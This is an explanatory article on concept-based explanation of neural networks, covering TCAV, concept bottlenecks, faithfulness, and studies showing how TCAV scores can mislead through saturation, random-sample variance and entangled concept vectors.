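# Concept-based explanation methods: TCAV and concept bottleneck language models

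## What it means to explain a model by named concepts

Concept-based explanation methods use concepts to explain why a neural network produced an output. A concept is a property people can name and recognise, such as "striped" in a photograph or "complains about price" in a restaurant review. Many other explanation methods give an importance score to each pixel or word of the input. Researchers first developed concept-based methods mainly for image classifiers and have since applied them to models that classify and write text. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV), which looks for concepts in an already trained network. A concept bottleneck instead makes the network compute its output from concepts.

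### Activations, logits and gradients

A neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, computes weighted sums of them, applies a simple non-linear function to the sums and passes the resulting list to the next layer. The first list encodes the input, such as the brightness of every pixel in an image. Training adjusts the weights so that the network's answers match the known answers on a large set of examples as closely as possible. The numbers a layer computes for one input are called its activations. There can be thousands of them, and a single one may not mean anything to a person. The last layer produces a raw score, called a logit, for each possible answer, and a fixed formula turns the logits into probabilities.

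A list of numbers is also a point in space. In a toy classifier of restaurant reviews with a two-unit layer, each review can be plotted as a point on a plane, with one coordinate per unit. Three reviews that complain about price are at (4, 1), (5, 2) and (6, 3). Three reviews without that complaint are at (1, 4), (2, 5) and (3, 6). The line where the two coordinates are equal separates the groups.

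A linear classifier is a rule that draws such a line. It multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and outputs yes or no depending on which side of a threshold the total falls. Here the rule can be "first number minus second number", which gives +3 for each price complaint and −3 for each of the other reviews. With three numbers per review the line becomes a plane, and with thousands it becomes a hyperplane, but the arithmetic stays the same. The arrow at right angles to the line, one step right and one step down, points towards the price complaints. In a real network, an arrow found this way is called a concept activation vector. The classifier is called a probe when it is used to test whether some piece of information can be read from a model's activations.

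A gradient lists how fast a quantity changes as each of the numbers behind it grows a little. Suppose the toy network computes its logit for "negative review" as twice the first activation plus the second. The gradient is then (2, 1). One step along the concept arrow adds 2 and takes away 1, so the logit rises by 1, and the output responds to the concept. (In a real network the later layers are not linear, so the gradient differs from input to input and holds only for tiny steps.)

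Now suppose the logit is the sum of the two activations. A step along the arrow adds 1 to one activation and subtracts 1 from the other, so the logit does not change. The logits are 5, 7 and 9 for both the complaints and the other reviews. The points and the dividing line have not moved, so complaints can still be identified perfectly from the layer, but the output does not depend on whether a review is a complaint.

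### Why scores for pixels and words leave the question open

Saliency maps, a common kind of explanation for image classifiers, use gradients to measure how fast the logit of a class changes with each pixel and show the result as a heatmap. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability research, points out that such maps can highlight influential regions but do not show how the model represents those pixels or what it does with them across its layers.

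*From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) describes a network that labels a photograph of a bird "Northern Flicker". The heatmap for this prediction highlights the head, especially the black eye and a red stripe. It does not show whether the stripe's colour or its shape mattered, or how much the head counted compared with the feathers. Nor is it specific to the flicker, since the heatmaps almost always highlight the head or upper body, whatever the bird. When Achtibat and colleagues broke the same prediction down by the features the network had detected in each region, the most relevant one was a dotted texture on the body.

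In an example from *Visual-TCAV* (2024), a network misclassifies an ox as a dalmatian, and the concept "spotted" accounts for more than half of the dalmatian logit. A heatmap could have shown which parts of the image influenced the prediction, but the viewer would have had to guess that the spots were responsible.

People can struggle to tell from a saliency map what a network relied on. Kim and colleagues trained networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a caption written into each picture, then tested the networks on pictures without captions to establish whether they relied on the image or the caption. They showed saliency maps to 50 online workers and asked how important the image and the caption had each been. The workers were right 52% of the time, where chance gives 50%, and were about as likely to be very confident in a wrong answer as in a right one. The experiment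 covered only two kinds of saliency map, and the researchers were introducing a rival method, so the result does not settle the case against saliency maps in general.

The same problem arises with text. Suppose a classifier labels the review "Eighteen dollars for a bowl of soup? What a joke." as negative, and a word-scoring method gives high scores to "eighteen", "dollars" and "joke". The restaurant's owner wants to know whether the model labeled the review negative because it complains about price. The scores are consistent with that explanation, but also with a model that responds to sarcasm or one that has learned that reviews mentioning sums of money tend to be bad. The owner would have to supply the concept herself, and she couldn't tell from the scores if she had supplied the wrong one.

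### Finding concepts or building them in

To compare the two strategies, we can split a network into two parts. The first part, h, turns an input x into the activations of a chosen layer, and the second, g, turns those activations into the output, so the whole model is g(h(x)). *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* (Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues, 2026) defines a concept as a function c that gives every possible input a number between 0 (absent) and 1 (present).

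Post hoc explanation leaves h and g unchanged. The analyst collects examples with and without the concept and looks for a function e of the activations such that e(h(x)) is close to c(x). In a separate step, the analyst relates the concept detected by e to the model's output. A concept bottleneck changes h. The designer trains the first half of the network to produce concept values, h(x) = (c₁(x), …, cₖ(x)), and the second half receives only these values as input.

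Post hoc methods have practical advantages. Kim and colleagues argue that rebuilding a model to make it interpretable can take a lot of resources for people who already have one that works well. Their method also lets an analyst ask about a concept that nobody had in mind during training. The drawback is that e is fitted after the model is trained and plays no part in producing its outputs, which would have been the same if the fit had come out differently. Gao, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, describe a "fidelity gap" between explanations of this sort and the model's true computation. They consider an explanation built in if its components lie on the path of the computation, so that changing one of them directly changes the output.

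A strict bottleneck is built to pass that test, but if the designer's list of concepts leaves out something the task needs, that information is lost and accuracy suffers. Many designs therefore add a side channel, a path without named concepts that runs beside the bottleneck and also feeds the output. Gao and colleagues still count such hybrids as built-in explanation, though with only partial fidelity. That seems generous, because once a side channel exists, the architecture no longer guarantees how much of an output came through the named concepts, and that share has to be measured.

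### Faithfulness

An explanation is faithful if the cause it gives for an output is the actual cause. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. They consider a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that sounds right but has little to do with how the model made the prediction. Such a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst kind for the judge to receive.

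Jacovi and Goldberg argue against testing an explanation's faithfulness by asking people whether it seems sensible or by checking whether it helps them make better decisions. To show why, they imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users soon trust the explanations that look more sensible, so they trust the model when it is right and perform better, even though none of the highlights accurately describe what the model did.

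The same paper warns those who favour built-in explanations that the claim that a model is "inherently interpretable" needs the same checks as any other. It cites the precedent of attention, the set of weights that determines how much each word draws on the others in many language models. Researchers had treated attention weights as a ready-made explanation until later experiments cast doubt on their faithfulness.

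Jacovi and Goldberg propose judging faithfulness by degree, for particular models and inputs, because they do not expect any method to be faithful without exception. An explanation is simpler than the model it explains, so it loses information and will not match the model on some inputs. Researchers have not agreed on a scale for faithfulness. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still calls it an open validation problem, because nobody can observe a model's decision process directly and indirect measures may capture different aspects of that process.

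### Presence, use and the right name

The explanation "The model rated this review as negative because it complains about price" is correct only if information about price complaints is present in the activations, the model uses that information, and "complains about price" correctly describes what the model uses. People often offer evidence for one of these claims as if it also supported the others.

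A probe tests whether information about a concept is present in a model, but this can reveal little about whether the model uses it. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained sentence encoders, networks that turn a sentence into one list of numbers, to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For some encoders, they used only training pairs in which the main verb of both sentences was in the past tense. Tense never varied, so it could not help with the task. A probe still read the tense of new sentences from these encoders with 78% to 83% accuracy, against 50% for guessing. Its accuracy was 80% to 83% for encoders trained on an equal amount of ordinary data.

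Much of this information came from the pretrained word embeddings, the lists of numbers representing individual words that training started from. When training started from random embeddings instead, accuracy for tense fell to between 60% and 63%. The control may be imperfect, because the automatic rule that sorted sentences by tense agreed with the benchmark's labels only 89% of the time, so a few sentences in other tenses may have been included. But Ravichander and colleagues also built artificial tasks in which the property was unrelated to the answer, and the networks still encoded it well above chance.

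To test whether a model uses a concept, researchers have to change something and watch the output. One method, steering, adds a multiple of the concept's direction to the activations while the model runs. If the behaviour in question changes consistently, Barez and colleagues accept this as evidence of causal influence. They add that a single intervention can shift several features at once, so a successful one does not by itself show that the named concept caused the change.

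Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, studied a 2018 language model using a common method for naming what a neuron, one number in the activations, represents. They collected the sentences for which the neuron was highest and looked for what those sentences shared. In one collection of texts, neuron 221 seemed to encode song titles, but other collections suggested quite different meanings. According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), which reviews the study, annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sentence sets for real neurons and 82% of those for random directions in the activation space. The figure for sentences picked at random was 14%, so the annotators were not simply seeing patterns everywhere. The study gives no confidence intervals, but the gap between 14% and the other two figures is hard to attribute to chance. Sentences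 that lie close together in the space resemble each other, so the sentences a direction collects can share a pattern even if the direction has no role in the model.

Concept vectors reverse the order, since the analyst begins with a name and a set of examples. The risk is that the examples share something besides the named concept. If all three complaints in the toy picture also contain a number, the arrow could equally represent "contains a number", and the six points could not show which it is. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) objects that TCAV completely lacks an evaluation of whether its directions are good. That is a little harsh, as Kim and colleagues did sort pictures along their directions and inspect the results by eye, but inspection by eye failed for neuron 221.

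With a bottleneck, the one of these claims that needs the most scrutiny is that a unit's name describes everything the unit carries. The designer trains the concepts into the model and can check each unit against labelled examples. Without a side channel, the output depends only on the units, although some of them may have no weight.

Both strategies assume that a concept can be separated inside the model, so that one direction or unit stands for "complains about price" and nothing else. They usually assume that a single straight direction is enough. Barez and colleagues regard this as a useful approximation that holds in some settings, not a universal law.

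## TCAV: testing whether an image classifier relies on stripes

A network that recognises zebras may rely on their stripes, the savannah behind them or their horse-like outline. A probe can show that a layer's activations contain information about stripes. TCAV also measures whether the zebra logit responds when that information changes. Kim and colleagues designed the method for analysts who may know little about machine learning. The analyst supplies example pictures and gets a number between 0 and 1 for each concept-class pair.

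### From example pictures to a concept arrow

The analyst collects pictures of the concept, such as photographs of striped objects, and a set of random pictures. For one test, Kim and colleagues took 30 pictures of each concept from a search engine.

The analyst then runs both sets through the network up to a chosen layer and records the activations. In an image network, these form a block with a width, a height and a number of channels, so the analyst flattens them into one list per picture. The analyst then trains a linear classifier to separate the lists for the striped pictures from those for the random ones, and scales the resulting CAV to a length of 1.

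The result depends on both the layer and the random pictures. When Kim and colleagues tested their classifiers on new pictures, the classifiers recognised colours accurately throughout the network but did better on people and objects in later layers. In *Concept Activation Vectors*, Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues (2025) point out that the choice of random pictures used as non-concept examples is rather arbitrary and can strongly affect both the arrow and the final score.

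### From sensitivities to a score

As in the previous section, h computes the layer's activations and g turns them into the output. Let gₖ be the logit of class k, here "zebra", and v the CAV for stripes. The conceptual sensitivity of a photograph x is

S(x) = lim_{ε→0} [gₖ(h(x) + εv) − gₖ(h(x))] / ε = ∇gₖ(h(x)) · v

The middle expression is the change in the logit when the activations move a tiny distance ε along the CAV, divided by ε. The expression on the right gives the same result without moving the activations. It is calculated by multiplying each entry of the logit's gradient by the matching entry of the CAV and adding up the products.

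To get from single photographs to the whole class, the analyst computes S(x) for every photograph in the set Xₖ of zebras and counts the positive values:

TCAV score = (number of x in Xₖ with S(x) > 0) / (number of x in Xₖ)

Suppose a layer has only two activations, the CAV for stripes is (0.6, 0.8), and the class contains five photographs.

| Photograph | Gradient | Sensitivity | Positive? |
|---|---|---|---|
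| 1 | (1, −0.5) | 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 | yes |
| 2 | (−1, 1) | −0.6 + 0.8 = 0.2 | yes |
| 3 | (0.5, −1) | 0.3 − 0.8 = −0.5 | no |
| 4 | (0.2, 0.1) | 0.12 + 0.08 = 0.2 | yes |
| 5 | (1, 1) | 0.6 + 0.8 = 1.4 | yes |

Four of the five sensitivities are positive, so the score is 0.8. The fifth photograph's logit rises seven times as fast as the first's, but both count equally. The score would still be 0.8 if the fifth photograph's sensitivity fell to 0.01, or the third's to −50. The score is the share of photographs with positive sensitivity, not the share of the logit that stripes account for.

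Kim and colleagues mention that one could use a measure that accounts for the size of the sensitivities. *CEBaB* (2022), a benchmark of restaurant reviews, follows this suggestion by using the raw sensitivities.

### Significance tests and relative concepts

Training a linear classifier produces a CAV even if the "concept" pictures are a random assortment, so a CAV's existence proves little. Kim and colleagues therefore train the linear classifier many times, typically 500, with a fresh batch of random pictures each time, and compute a TCAV score for every run. They then use a two-sided t-test to check whether the average score differs from 0.5, the value they expect if steps along the CAV raise the logit as often as they lower it. They apply a Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of hypotheses (with two hypotheses, the customary 0.05 becomes 0.025),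 and discard CAVs that fail the test.

Schrouff, Baur and colleagues (2021), who checked with the method's creators, report in *Best of both worlds* that the published code does something slightly different. It compares the concept's scores with those of CAVs trained only on random pictures. This matters because a meaningless CAV does not always score 0.5.

Another difficulty is that the CAVs for related concepts, such as brown hair and black hair, tend to point in similar directions. Kim and colleagues therefore also train relative CAVs, replacing the random pictures with pictures of competing concepts. A relative CAV for stripes might separate striped pictures from dotted and meshed ones. A high score then means that moving away from dots and meshes towards stripes tends to raise the zebra logit. This is a narrower claim than that stripes matter, because the comparison ignores whatever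 the three textures have in common. With only two concepts, swapping them reverses the CAV and changes the sign of every sensitivity. If brown hair scores 0.9 against black hair, black hair scores 0.1 against brown, even if the network relies on both.

### The experiments of 2018

Kim and colleagues applied TCAV to the image classifiers GoogLeNet and Inception V3, using relative CAVs for many of the results. Unsurprisingly, red mattered for fire engines, stripes for zebras, and Siberian huskies for dogsleds. For dumbbells, the concept "arms" scored higher than the alternatives, which was consistent with an earlier observation that a network's internal picture of a dumbbell included an arm.

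Other findings suggested biases. The concept "female" was highly relevant to the class "apron", and a concept for one race was relevant to "ping-pong ball", although nobody had trained the networks to recognise gender or race. In one layer "dotted" got a high score for zebras but failed the significance test. Among the CAVs that passed, "striped" was always the most important texture for zebras.

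None of this proves that the scores are right, because nobody knows independently how much GoogLeNet relies on stripes. The experiment with captioned pictures from the previous section was meant to provide a known answer to check the scores against. Kim and colleagues trained four networks, varying how reliable the captions were. The captions always matched the pictures in one training set, while in another 30% of the pictures had a random word, such as "rabbit" on a picture of a cab. They judged how much each network relied on the image by how accurately it classified pictures without captions.

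Kim and colleagues trained one set of CAVs on the images and another on the captions, with all the other pixels shuffled. For cabs, every network did well without captions, and the TCAV score for the image concept was always high. For cucumbers, accuracy without captions rose as the captions in training became less reliable, and the score for the image concept rose with it. These results are encouraging, but they cover only four networks and two classes. The standard of comparison is also approximate, as Kim and colleagues acknowledge. Accuracy without captions is a fair guide to which cue a network depended on, but it doesn't determine what the TCAV score should be when a network uses both.

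The 50 people who did little better than chance with saliency maps were judging two of these networks, one trained with perfectly reliable captions and the other with completely unreliable ones. Whenever one of the two kinds of map conveyed the right answer, the other did not. No participant saw a TCAV score. The researchers computed and read the scores themselves, so the study doesn't show whether people would have done better with TCAV.

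The last experiment tested a model that grades diabetic retinopathy, a treatable disease that threatens sight, from photographs of the retina. Grades run from 0 (no disease) to 4 (most advanced), and doctors assign them by looking for signs such as tiny aneurysms or scars from laser treatment. For grade 4, the signs doctors look for had high TCAV scores and an irrelevant sign had a low one. For grade 1, however, a type of aneurysm more typical of grade 2 also scored fairly high. This matched a known fault of the model, which often graded mild cases as moderate. The doctor who reviewed the results said she would like to tell the model to give that sign less weight for grade 1.

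TCAV offers no way to do this, since it only measures. It did lead an expert to a plausible explanation of an error, which is what an analyst would want from it. The evidence for that explanation is one doctor's reading and a match between two patterns. Kim and colleagues did not edit the aneurysms out of the photographs to see whether the grades changed.

### Why irrelevant concepts can score 0 or 1

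A concept with no bearing on a class can get a TCAV score near 0 or 1, rather than the 0.5 we might expect, when the part of the network after the chosen layer is close to linear. In the restaurant-review example of the previous section, the logit for "negative" was twice the first activation plus the second, so the gradient was (2, 1) for every review. A CAV of (0.5, −0.87) then has a sensitivity of 0.13 for every review and a TCAV score of 1. Turning the CAV by about six degrees, to (0.4, −0.92), changes every sensitivity to −0.12 and the score to 0, even though the logit barely responds to either direction.

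Real networks come close to this. *Robust Semantic Interpretability* (Pfau, Young et al., 2021) used a variant of TCAV and found that scores were more extreme in layers nearer the output, where less of the network remains and the rest is closer to linear.

Schrouff and colleagues, who include Been Kim, the first author of the TCAV paper, demonstrated the consequences on a task so simple that they knew the right answer. They trained a small network to tell vertical bars from horizontal ones in noisy pictures, with the bars coloured red or green independently of their orientation. The network classified every test picture correctly, and changing a bar's colour moved its output by only 0.0011 on average. A linear classifier could still identify the colour perfectly from every layer, and colour passed TCAV's test for significant influence in two of the three layers. When Schrouff and colleagues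 retrained the CAVs on resampled pictures, the scores of irrelevant concepts tended to jump between 0 and 1 instead of settling near 0.5.

A t-test over hundreds of runs does not offer much protection against accepting an irrelevant concept. Suppose such a concept scores 1 in 60% of 500 runs and 0 in the other 40%. The average is 0.6 and the standard error about 0.02, so the difference from 0.5 is highly significant, even though 40% of the runs point to the opposite conclusion. With enough runs, the test can detect a difference from 0.5 that is too small to matter.

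Pfau and colleagues tested TCAV for false alarms on GoogLeNet, using concepts that seemed unrelated to the class: textures for great white sharks and colours for aprons. TCAV with its t-test found a significant influence every time. They recommend a permutation test, which shuffles the labels of the concept pictures, retrains the classifier and checks how often the resulting meaningless CAVs produce a score as extreme as the real one. This test raised no false alarms when they used their own sensitivity score and corrected for multiple testing. With TCAV's score, it still flagged 60% of the shark results before correction, so changing the test alone does not remove all the false alarms. These false-alarm rates are correct only if the network ignores texture in sharks, which nobody has established.

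Even a relevant concept can have an unstable TCAV score, because the score depends on which random pictures the analyst draws. *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (Wenkmann and Garreau, 2025) proves, under mild assumptions, that the variance of the CAV shrinks in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of random pictures. Experiments on images, tables, text and combinations of images and text agreed. The variance of the TCAV score, however, often stopped falling as N grew. Wenkmann and Garreau attribute this mainly to inputs whose sensitivity is close to zero, because a tiny change in the CAV can flip the sign of that sensitivity.

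A larger turn in the CAV can change the score. If another batch of random pictures had produced the CAV (0.8, 0.6) instead of (0.6, 0.8), the second zebra photograph's sensitivity would have been −0.2 instead of 0.2, and the score across the five photographs would have been 0.6 instead of 0.8.

Wenkmann and Garreau advise analysts who want a stable score to split their random pictures into several modest batches, train a CAV on each and average the scores. This supports Kim and colleagues' 2018 recommendation to repeat runs. But averaging reduces only the variation caused by the choice of random pictures. The concept pictures are the same in every run, so if all the striped pictures happen to show fabric, even 500 runs will all produce CAVs that partly represent fabric.

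### A tiny step and a whole concept

A sensitivity is the slope of the logit at one point. Someone who asks whether a network relies on stripes usually wants to know how the prediction would change without them, and the slope may not show this. Suppose a logit rises by 1 as the amount of stripes goes from 0 to 1, then stays level. A zebra photograph with an amount of 2 has a sensitivity of zero, so TCAV counts it as not positive, even though removing the stripes would lower the logit by 1. Researchers call this gradient saturation.

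The slope can also mislead in the other direction. Schrouff and colleagues point out that a high sensitivity does not measure how much the concept contributed to the prediction. Strengthening the concept might raise the class probability from 0.1 to 0.9, or only from 0.9 to 0.92.

Pfau and colleagues compared TCAV's sensitivities with the effects of editing images. They trained a network to find cancer in images of lymph-node tissue, after raising the contrast of the cancerous tissue so that the network could identify it by contrast. They then changed the contrast of each test image by 3% and recorded how far the prediction moved. If TCAV's sensitivities reflected reliance on contrast, they should have ranked the images in roughly the same order as these measured effects. Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, was −0.09. Their own score, which takes a step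 of fixed length along the CAV and measures the change in the predicted probability, had a tau of 0.85.

Those figures come from the layer where TCAV did worst. In three other layers, its sensitivities put 68% to 70% of image pairs in the right order, compared with 83% to 91% for the rival score and 50% for guessing. Pfau and colleagues attribute TCAV's lower accuracy to its tiny step, since a slope misses any bend in the function further along. But when they lengthened the step from 0.1 to 1 and then to 10, the average change in probability grew tenfold each time, as it would along a straight line, which makes their explanation less certain. Whatever the cause, a sensitivity can be a poor guide to how an edit to one image would change the classifier's output. Kim and colleagues had offered TCAV as a summary of a whole class, which this experiment does not test directly.

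The rival score also did poorly on a second dataset, in which Pfau and colleagues changed the texture of clothes in pictures. It ordered 64% of pairs correctly, compared with 53% for TCAV. They concluded that in most layers the network did not represent a texture the same way for every picture, so no single vector could represent it.

The arrow can point in the wrong direction even if the concept has a direction of its own. In *Navigating Neural Space*, Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) added known marks, such as timestamps, to medical images and found that the arrow from a linear classifier diverged from the direction in which the mark moved the activations. It diverged because a classifier also adjusts its boundary to unrelated variation in the images.

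### Integrated conceptual sensitivity

Schrouff and colleagues' answer to saturation is to average the slope over a path. The path runs in a straight line from a baseline, a set of activations that stands for missing information, to the activations of the picture. They borrowed the idea from integrated gradients, a method that does the same for pixels. With a for the picture's activations, a′ for the baseline and pₖ for the probability of class k, integrated conceptual sensitivity (ICS) is

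ICS(x) = [(a − a′) · v] × ∫₀¹ ∇pₖ(a′ + t(a − a′)) · v dt

The factor in square brackets is the distance between the baseline and the picture, measured along the CAV. The integral is the average sensitivity along the path between them. For the logit that levels off, with a baseline of no stripes, the distance is 2. The slope is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so the average sensitivity is ½. Multiplying the distance by this average gives 1, which is the amount the logit would lose without stripes. For a whole class, Schrouff and colleagues average the ICS values, so their size counts as well as their sign.

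For the last layer of a network with two classes, and a baseline at which the network is undecided, ICS simplifies to cos²θ × (p − 0.5), where p is the predicted probability and θ is the angle between the CAV and the weights that produce the output. TCAV gives a score of 1 both to a concept whose CAV is almost at right angles to the weights, with a cosine of 0.1, and to one whose CAV is nearly parallel to them, with a cosine of 0.9. For a picture that the network classifies with near certainty, ICS is about 0.005 for the first concept and 0.4 for the second.

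On the coloured bars, ICS gave the expected values, close to zero for colour and around 50% or −50% for orientation, depending on whether the bar was vertical or horizontal. Schrouff and colleagues then tested more realistic pictures, made by pasting objects such as dogs onto scenes such as bedrooms. They trained one network to name the object and another to name the scene. For each concept, they took its score in the network whose task depended on it and subtracted its highest score in the other network. TCAV should give a difference of 0.5 (1 minus 0.5), while for ICS a larger difference is better. In the last layer of ResNet-50, the TCAV interval for "dog" ran from 0 to 1, which is uninformative. The ICS interval ran from 0.70 to 0.79, and the median differences for the six concepts tested were between 0.73 and 0.92.

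Those good results depend on the baseline. Schrouff and colleagues obtained them with a baseline made by moving the picture's own activations a set distance backwards along the CAV. With a black picture as the baseline, the differences in the same layer shrank to between 0.15 and 0.21, and with a baseline at which the network was undecided, they were at most 0.06. In an early layer, ICS hardly distinguished the two networks even with the best baseline. The analyst also chooses the length of the backward step, and a long enough step makes every direction look relevant. ICS avoids TCAV's erratic zeros and ones, but its result can change severalfold with the analyst's choice of baseline.

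The two methods disagree about photographs of basketball. TCAV gave concepts for gender and race scores of 0.85 and 0.91, not far below the score of 1 for the ball, the hoop, the floor and the jersey. ICS ranked the ball first, and its scores for gender and race were indistinguishable from those of CAVs trained on shuffled labels. The finding about "female" and aprons rests on the same kind of TCAV score, so it may overstate the network's reliance on gender. Schrouff and colleagues warn that the ICS result does not prove the network unbiased. Another reason for caution is that ICS shrinks quickly when the CAV estimates the concept's direction poorly, and the classifier for race was right only about 75% of the time, against 99% for the concepts related to the game.

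Schrouff and colleagues also ran the kind of study that was missing in 2018, but with ICS instead of TCAV. They asked 78 machine-learning researchers and practitioners to guess whether a network would classify each of 40 pictures as a zebra. Participants who saw no explanation were right 69% of the time. A second group, which saw how strongly the network relied on each concept across the whole class, was right 65% of the time. A third group also saw the ICS values for each picture and was right 82% of the time.

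This result may overstate the success of explanations of single pictures, because participants could have inferred part of the answer from the ICS values alone. ICS measures a concept's contribution to the predicted probability, so if a network gives "zebra" almost no probability anywhere along the path, every concept will score close to zero. Participants could have guessed "not zebra" from a row of zeros without understanding why, and some wondered whether they should read the zeros that way. On pictures that the network got wrong, the improvement from 68% to 74% was not statistically significant.

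Moving the activations backwards along a CAV is also different from taking the stripes off a zebra. Schrouff and colleagues note that there may be no picture that would produce the altered activations. In some cases they did find one, but it looked identical to the original, and the network's prediction had not changed even though the activations had crossed the concept's boundary. *Explaining Explainability* (2024) found that CAVs can be entangled, so moving backwards along one may remove other concepts as well as the named one.

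## When concept vectors mix related concepts

A CAV for stripes may also represent other things that the striped pictures have in common. Nicolson, Schut and colleagues tested CAVs for this entanglement in *Explaining Explainability*. They also tested whether a CAV has the same meaning in different layers and whether it depends on where the concept appears in the picture.

### Red triangles

With ordinary photographs, nobody knows exactly how the concepts relate to a network's answers. Nicolson and colleagues therefore created Elements, a dataset of generated pictures that each contain several small objects. They controlled each object's colour, brightness, size, shape, texture and position. They also defined the classes, such as "striped triangles", so they knew which concepts an accurate network had to use.

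They trained networks on versions of Elements that differed only in how "red" and "triangle" were related, then compared the CAVs by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite vectors. When every combination of colour and shape was equally likely, the similarity between the CAVs for "red" and "triangle" was not positive. When only triangles could be red, it was slightly positive. When every red shape was a triangle and every triangle was red, the two CAVs were almost as similar as two CAVs for the same concept. CAVs for colours that excluded each other often had negative similarities, so the CAV for "red" also represented "not blue" and "not green".

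Entanglement affected the TCAV scores too. When all combinations were equally likely, only stripes and triangles scored high across several layers for the class "striped triangles". When only triangles could be red, "red" scored high as well. Nicolson and colleagues consider that score misleading, because the network correctly classified all 2,374 test pictures that contained a striped triangle and so was unlikely to be using red. But a network that used red as an extra clue would also have classified those pictures correctly, because anything red and striped in that version of the data is a striped triangle. Pictures of red striped squares would be a better test.

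They advise computing the similarities between all the CAVs in a study and checking them against the expected relations between the concepts. A high score for one concept may be due to a related one.

### Layers and positions

Suppose v₁ and v₂ are CAVs for the same concept in an earlier and a later layer, and f is the part of the network between them. Nicolson and colleagues call the CAVs consistent if, for every input with activations a₁ in the earlier layer,

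f(a₁ + v₁) = f(a₁) + v₂

For v₁ and v₂ to be consistent, a step along v₁ in the earlier layer must change the later layer by v₂, whatever the picture. The researchers prove that this is possible only if f, the function from the earlier layer to the later one, is the sum of a linear function and a function that repeats with every step of v₁. A real network is unlikely to meet that condition. In ResNet-50, an image classifier, the CAVs for stripes in two late layers matched better than random CAVs did, but not exactly. Even a v₂ optimised for consistency left some error.

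TCAV scores from different layers can therefore contradict each other. In one network trained on Elements, the concept "cross" seemed to raise the logit of a class in one layer and lower it in the next, although linear classifiers recognised shapes with over 93% accuracy in every layer. Nicolson and colleagues counted how many layers had TCAV scores above the score for random CAVs and how many had scores below it. For 23% of the concept-class pairs in Elements and 14% of those they tested in ResNet-50, at least a quarter of the layers disagreed with the rest. The layers split evenly for 5.5% and 2.1% of pairs, respectively. An analyst who tests one layer will usually get the majority result but cannot tell when it is the minority one, so the researchers recommend testing several.

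A CAV can also represent stripes in only one part of the picture. To check for this, the analyst can reshape the CAV to match the activations before flattening and measure its length at each position. When Nicolson and colleagues trained CAVs on pictures with the concept only on the left, the lengths were large on the left and close to zero elsewhere. They recommend plotting these lengths before trusting a CAV.

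This dependence on position can be useful. For the class "striped triangles on the left", the CAVs for stripes on the left and triangles on the left had high scores, while the CAVs for the same concepts on the right often scored no differently from random CAVs. The comparison shows that the network's response to stripes depends on where they are.

### Plausible scores for melanoma

The researchers applied their checks to a network that detects melanoma, a skin cancer, in photographs of skin lesions. They trained CAVs for signs doctors look for, such as irregular blood vessels. When the non-concept examples were random pictures, the linear classifiers were only 50% to 65% accurate, where guessing would give 50%. Accuracy rose to between 60% and 75% when the examples were pictures that experts had labelled as lacking the sign.

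The TCAV scores looked sensible, since irregular signs scored high for malignant lesions and many scores agreed across layers. But among the better-performing CAVs, the one for "regular vascular structures" was more similar to the one for "irregular vascular structures" than to any other. Nicolson and colleagues suspect this happened because both CAVs used the same non-concept images. Each CAV may largely have represented the presence of visible blood vessels. The similarity was only 0.11, which is weak evidence by itself, but low accuracy was already a reason for doubt. The researchers concluded that neither set of CAVs for the medical signs could give meaningful scores, even though the results matched medical knowledge.

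### Four meanings of "separable"

When researchers assume that a concept is separable, they may be assuming any of the following:

- A plane can divide the activations of inputs with the concept from those of inputs without it.
- One direction represents the concept, so adding the concept to any input moves the activations the same way.
- That direction carries no other concept.
- Activations moved along the direction are still ones the network could produce for a real input.

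High classifier accuracy supports only the claim about the plane, and only if it is measured on new examples. With thousands of activations and a few dozen pictures, a plane can almost always separate the training pictures, even with shuffled labels.

Suppose adding stripes to an image changes its two activations by (2, 1) for a horse and by (2, −1) for a cat. A classifier with the concept vector (1, 0) uses only the first activation and identifies stripes perfectly on both animals. But if the logit increases with the second activation and doesn't depend on the first, stripes raise the logit for the horse and lower it for the cat. The sensitivity along (1, 0) is zero for both animals, so it misses both effects.

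A classifier's accuracy doesn't show that its direction represents only one concept. If red and triangles always appear together, a classifier can recognise red perfectly with a direction that represents both. Accuracy also doesn't show what happens further along the direction, because the classifier has only been given activations the network actually produced. That matters little for TCAV, which takes a tiny step, but a lot for steering, which moves the activations a long way. In tests with larger steps, Nicolson and colleagues scaled the CAVs to the typical size of a layer's activations to keep the results realistic.

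### Separating examples and describing the concept

Pahde and colleagues use the term "directional divergence" for the mismatch between the vector a classifier learns for a concept and the direction in which that concept moves the activations. This mismatch can change the sign of the computed sensitivity to the concept.

Suppose stripes add 1 to the first of two activations and nothing to the second. Subtracting the average activations for plain pictures from those for striped pictures then gives (1, 0). Both activations also vary for reasons unrelated to stripes, mostly the picture's brightness. This noise has a variance of 1 in each activation and a correlation of 0.8 between them.

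Someone who looks only at the first activation will mistake some bright plain pictures for striped ones. Subtracting 0.8 times the second activation corrects for much of the brightness. The variance of the noise falls from 1 to 0.36, while the groups remain 1 apart. If the noise follows a bell curve and the groups are equally large, accuracy rises from 69% to 80%. The best separating direction is therefore (1, −0.8), or about (0.78, −0.62) when scaled to a length of 1. In general it is proportional to

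Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀)

where μ₁ and μ₀ are the average activations with and without the concept and Σ is the covariance matrix of the noise, which lists the variances and how the activations vary together.

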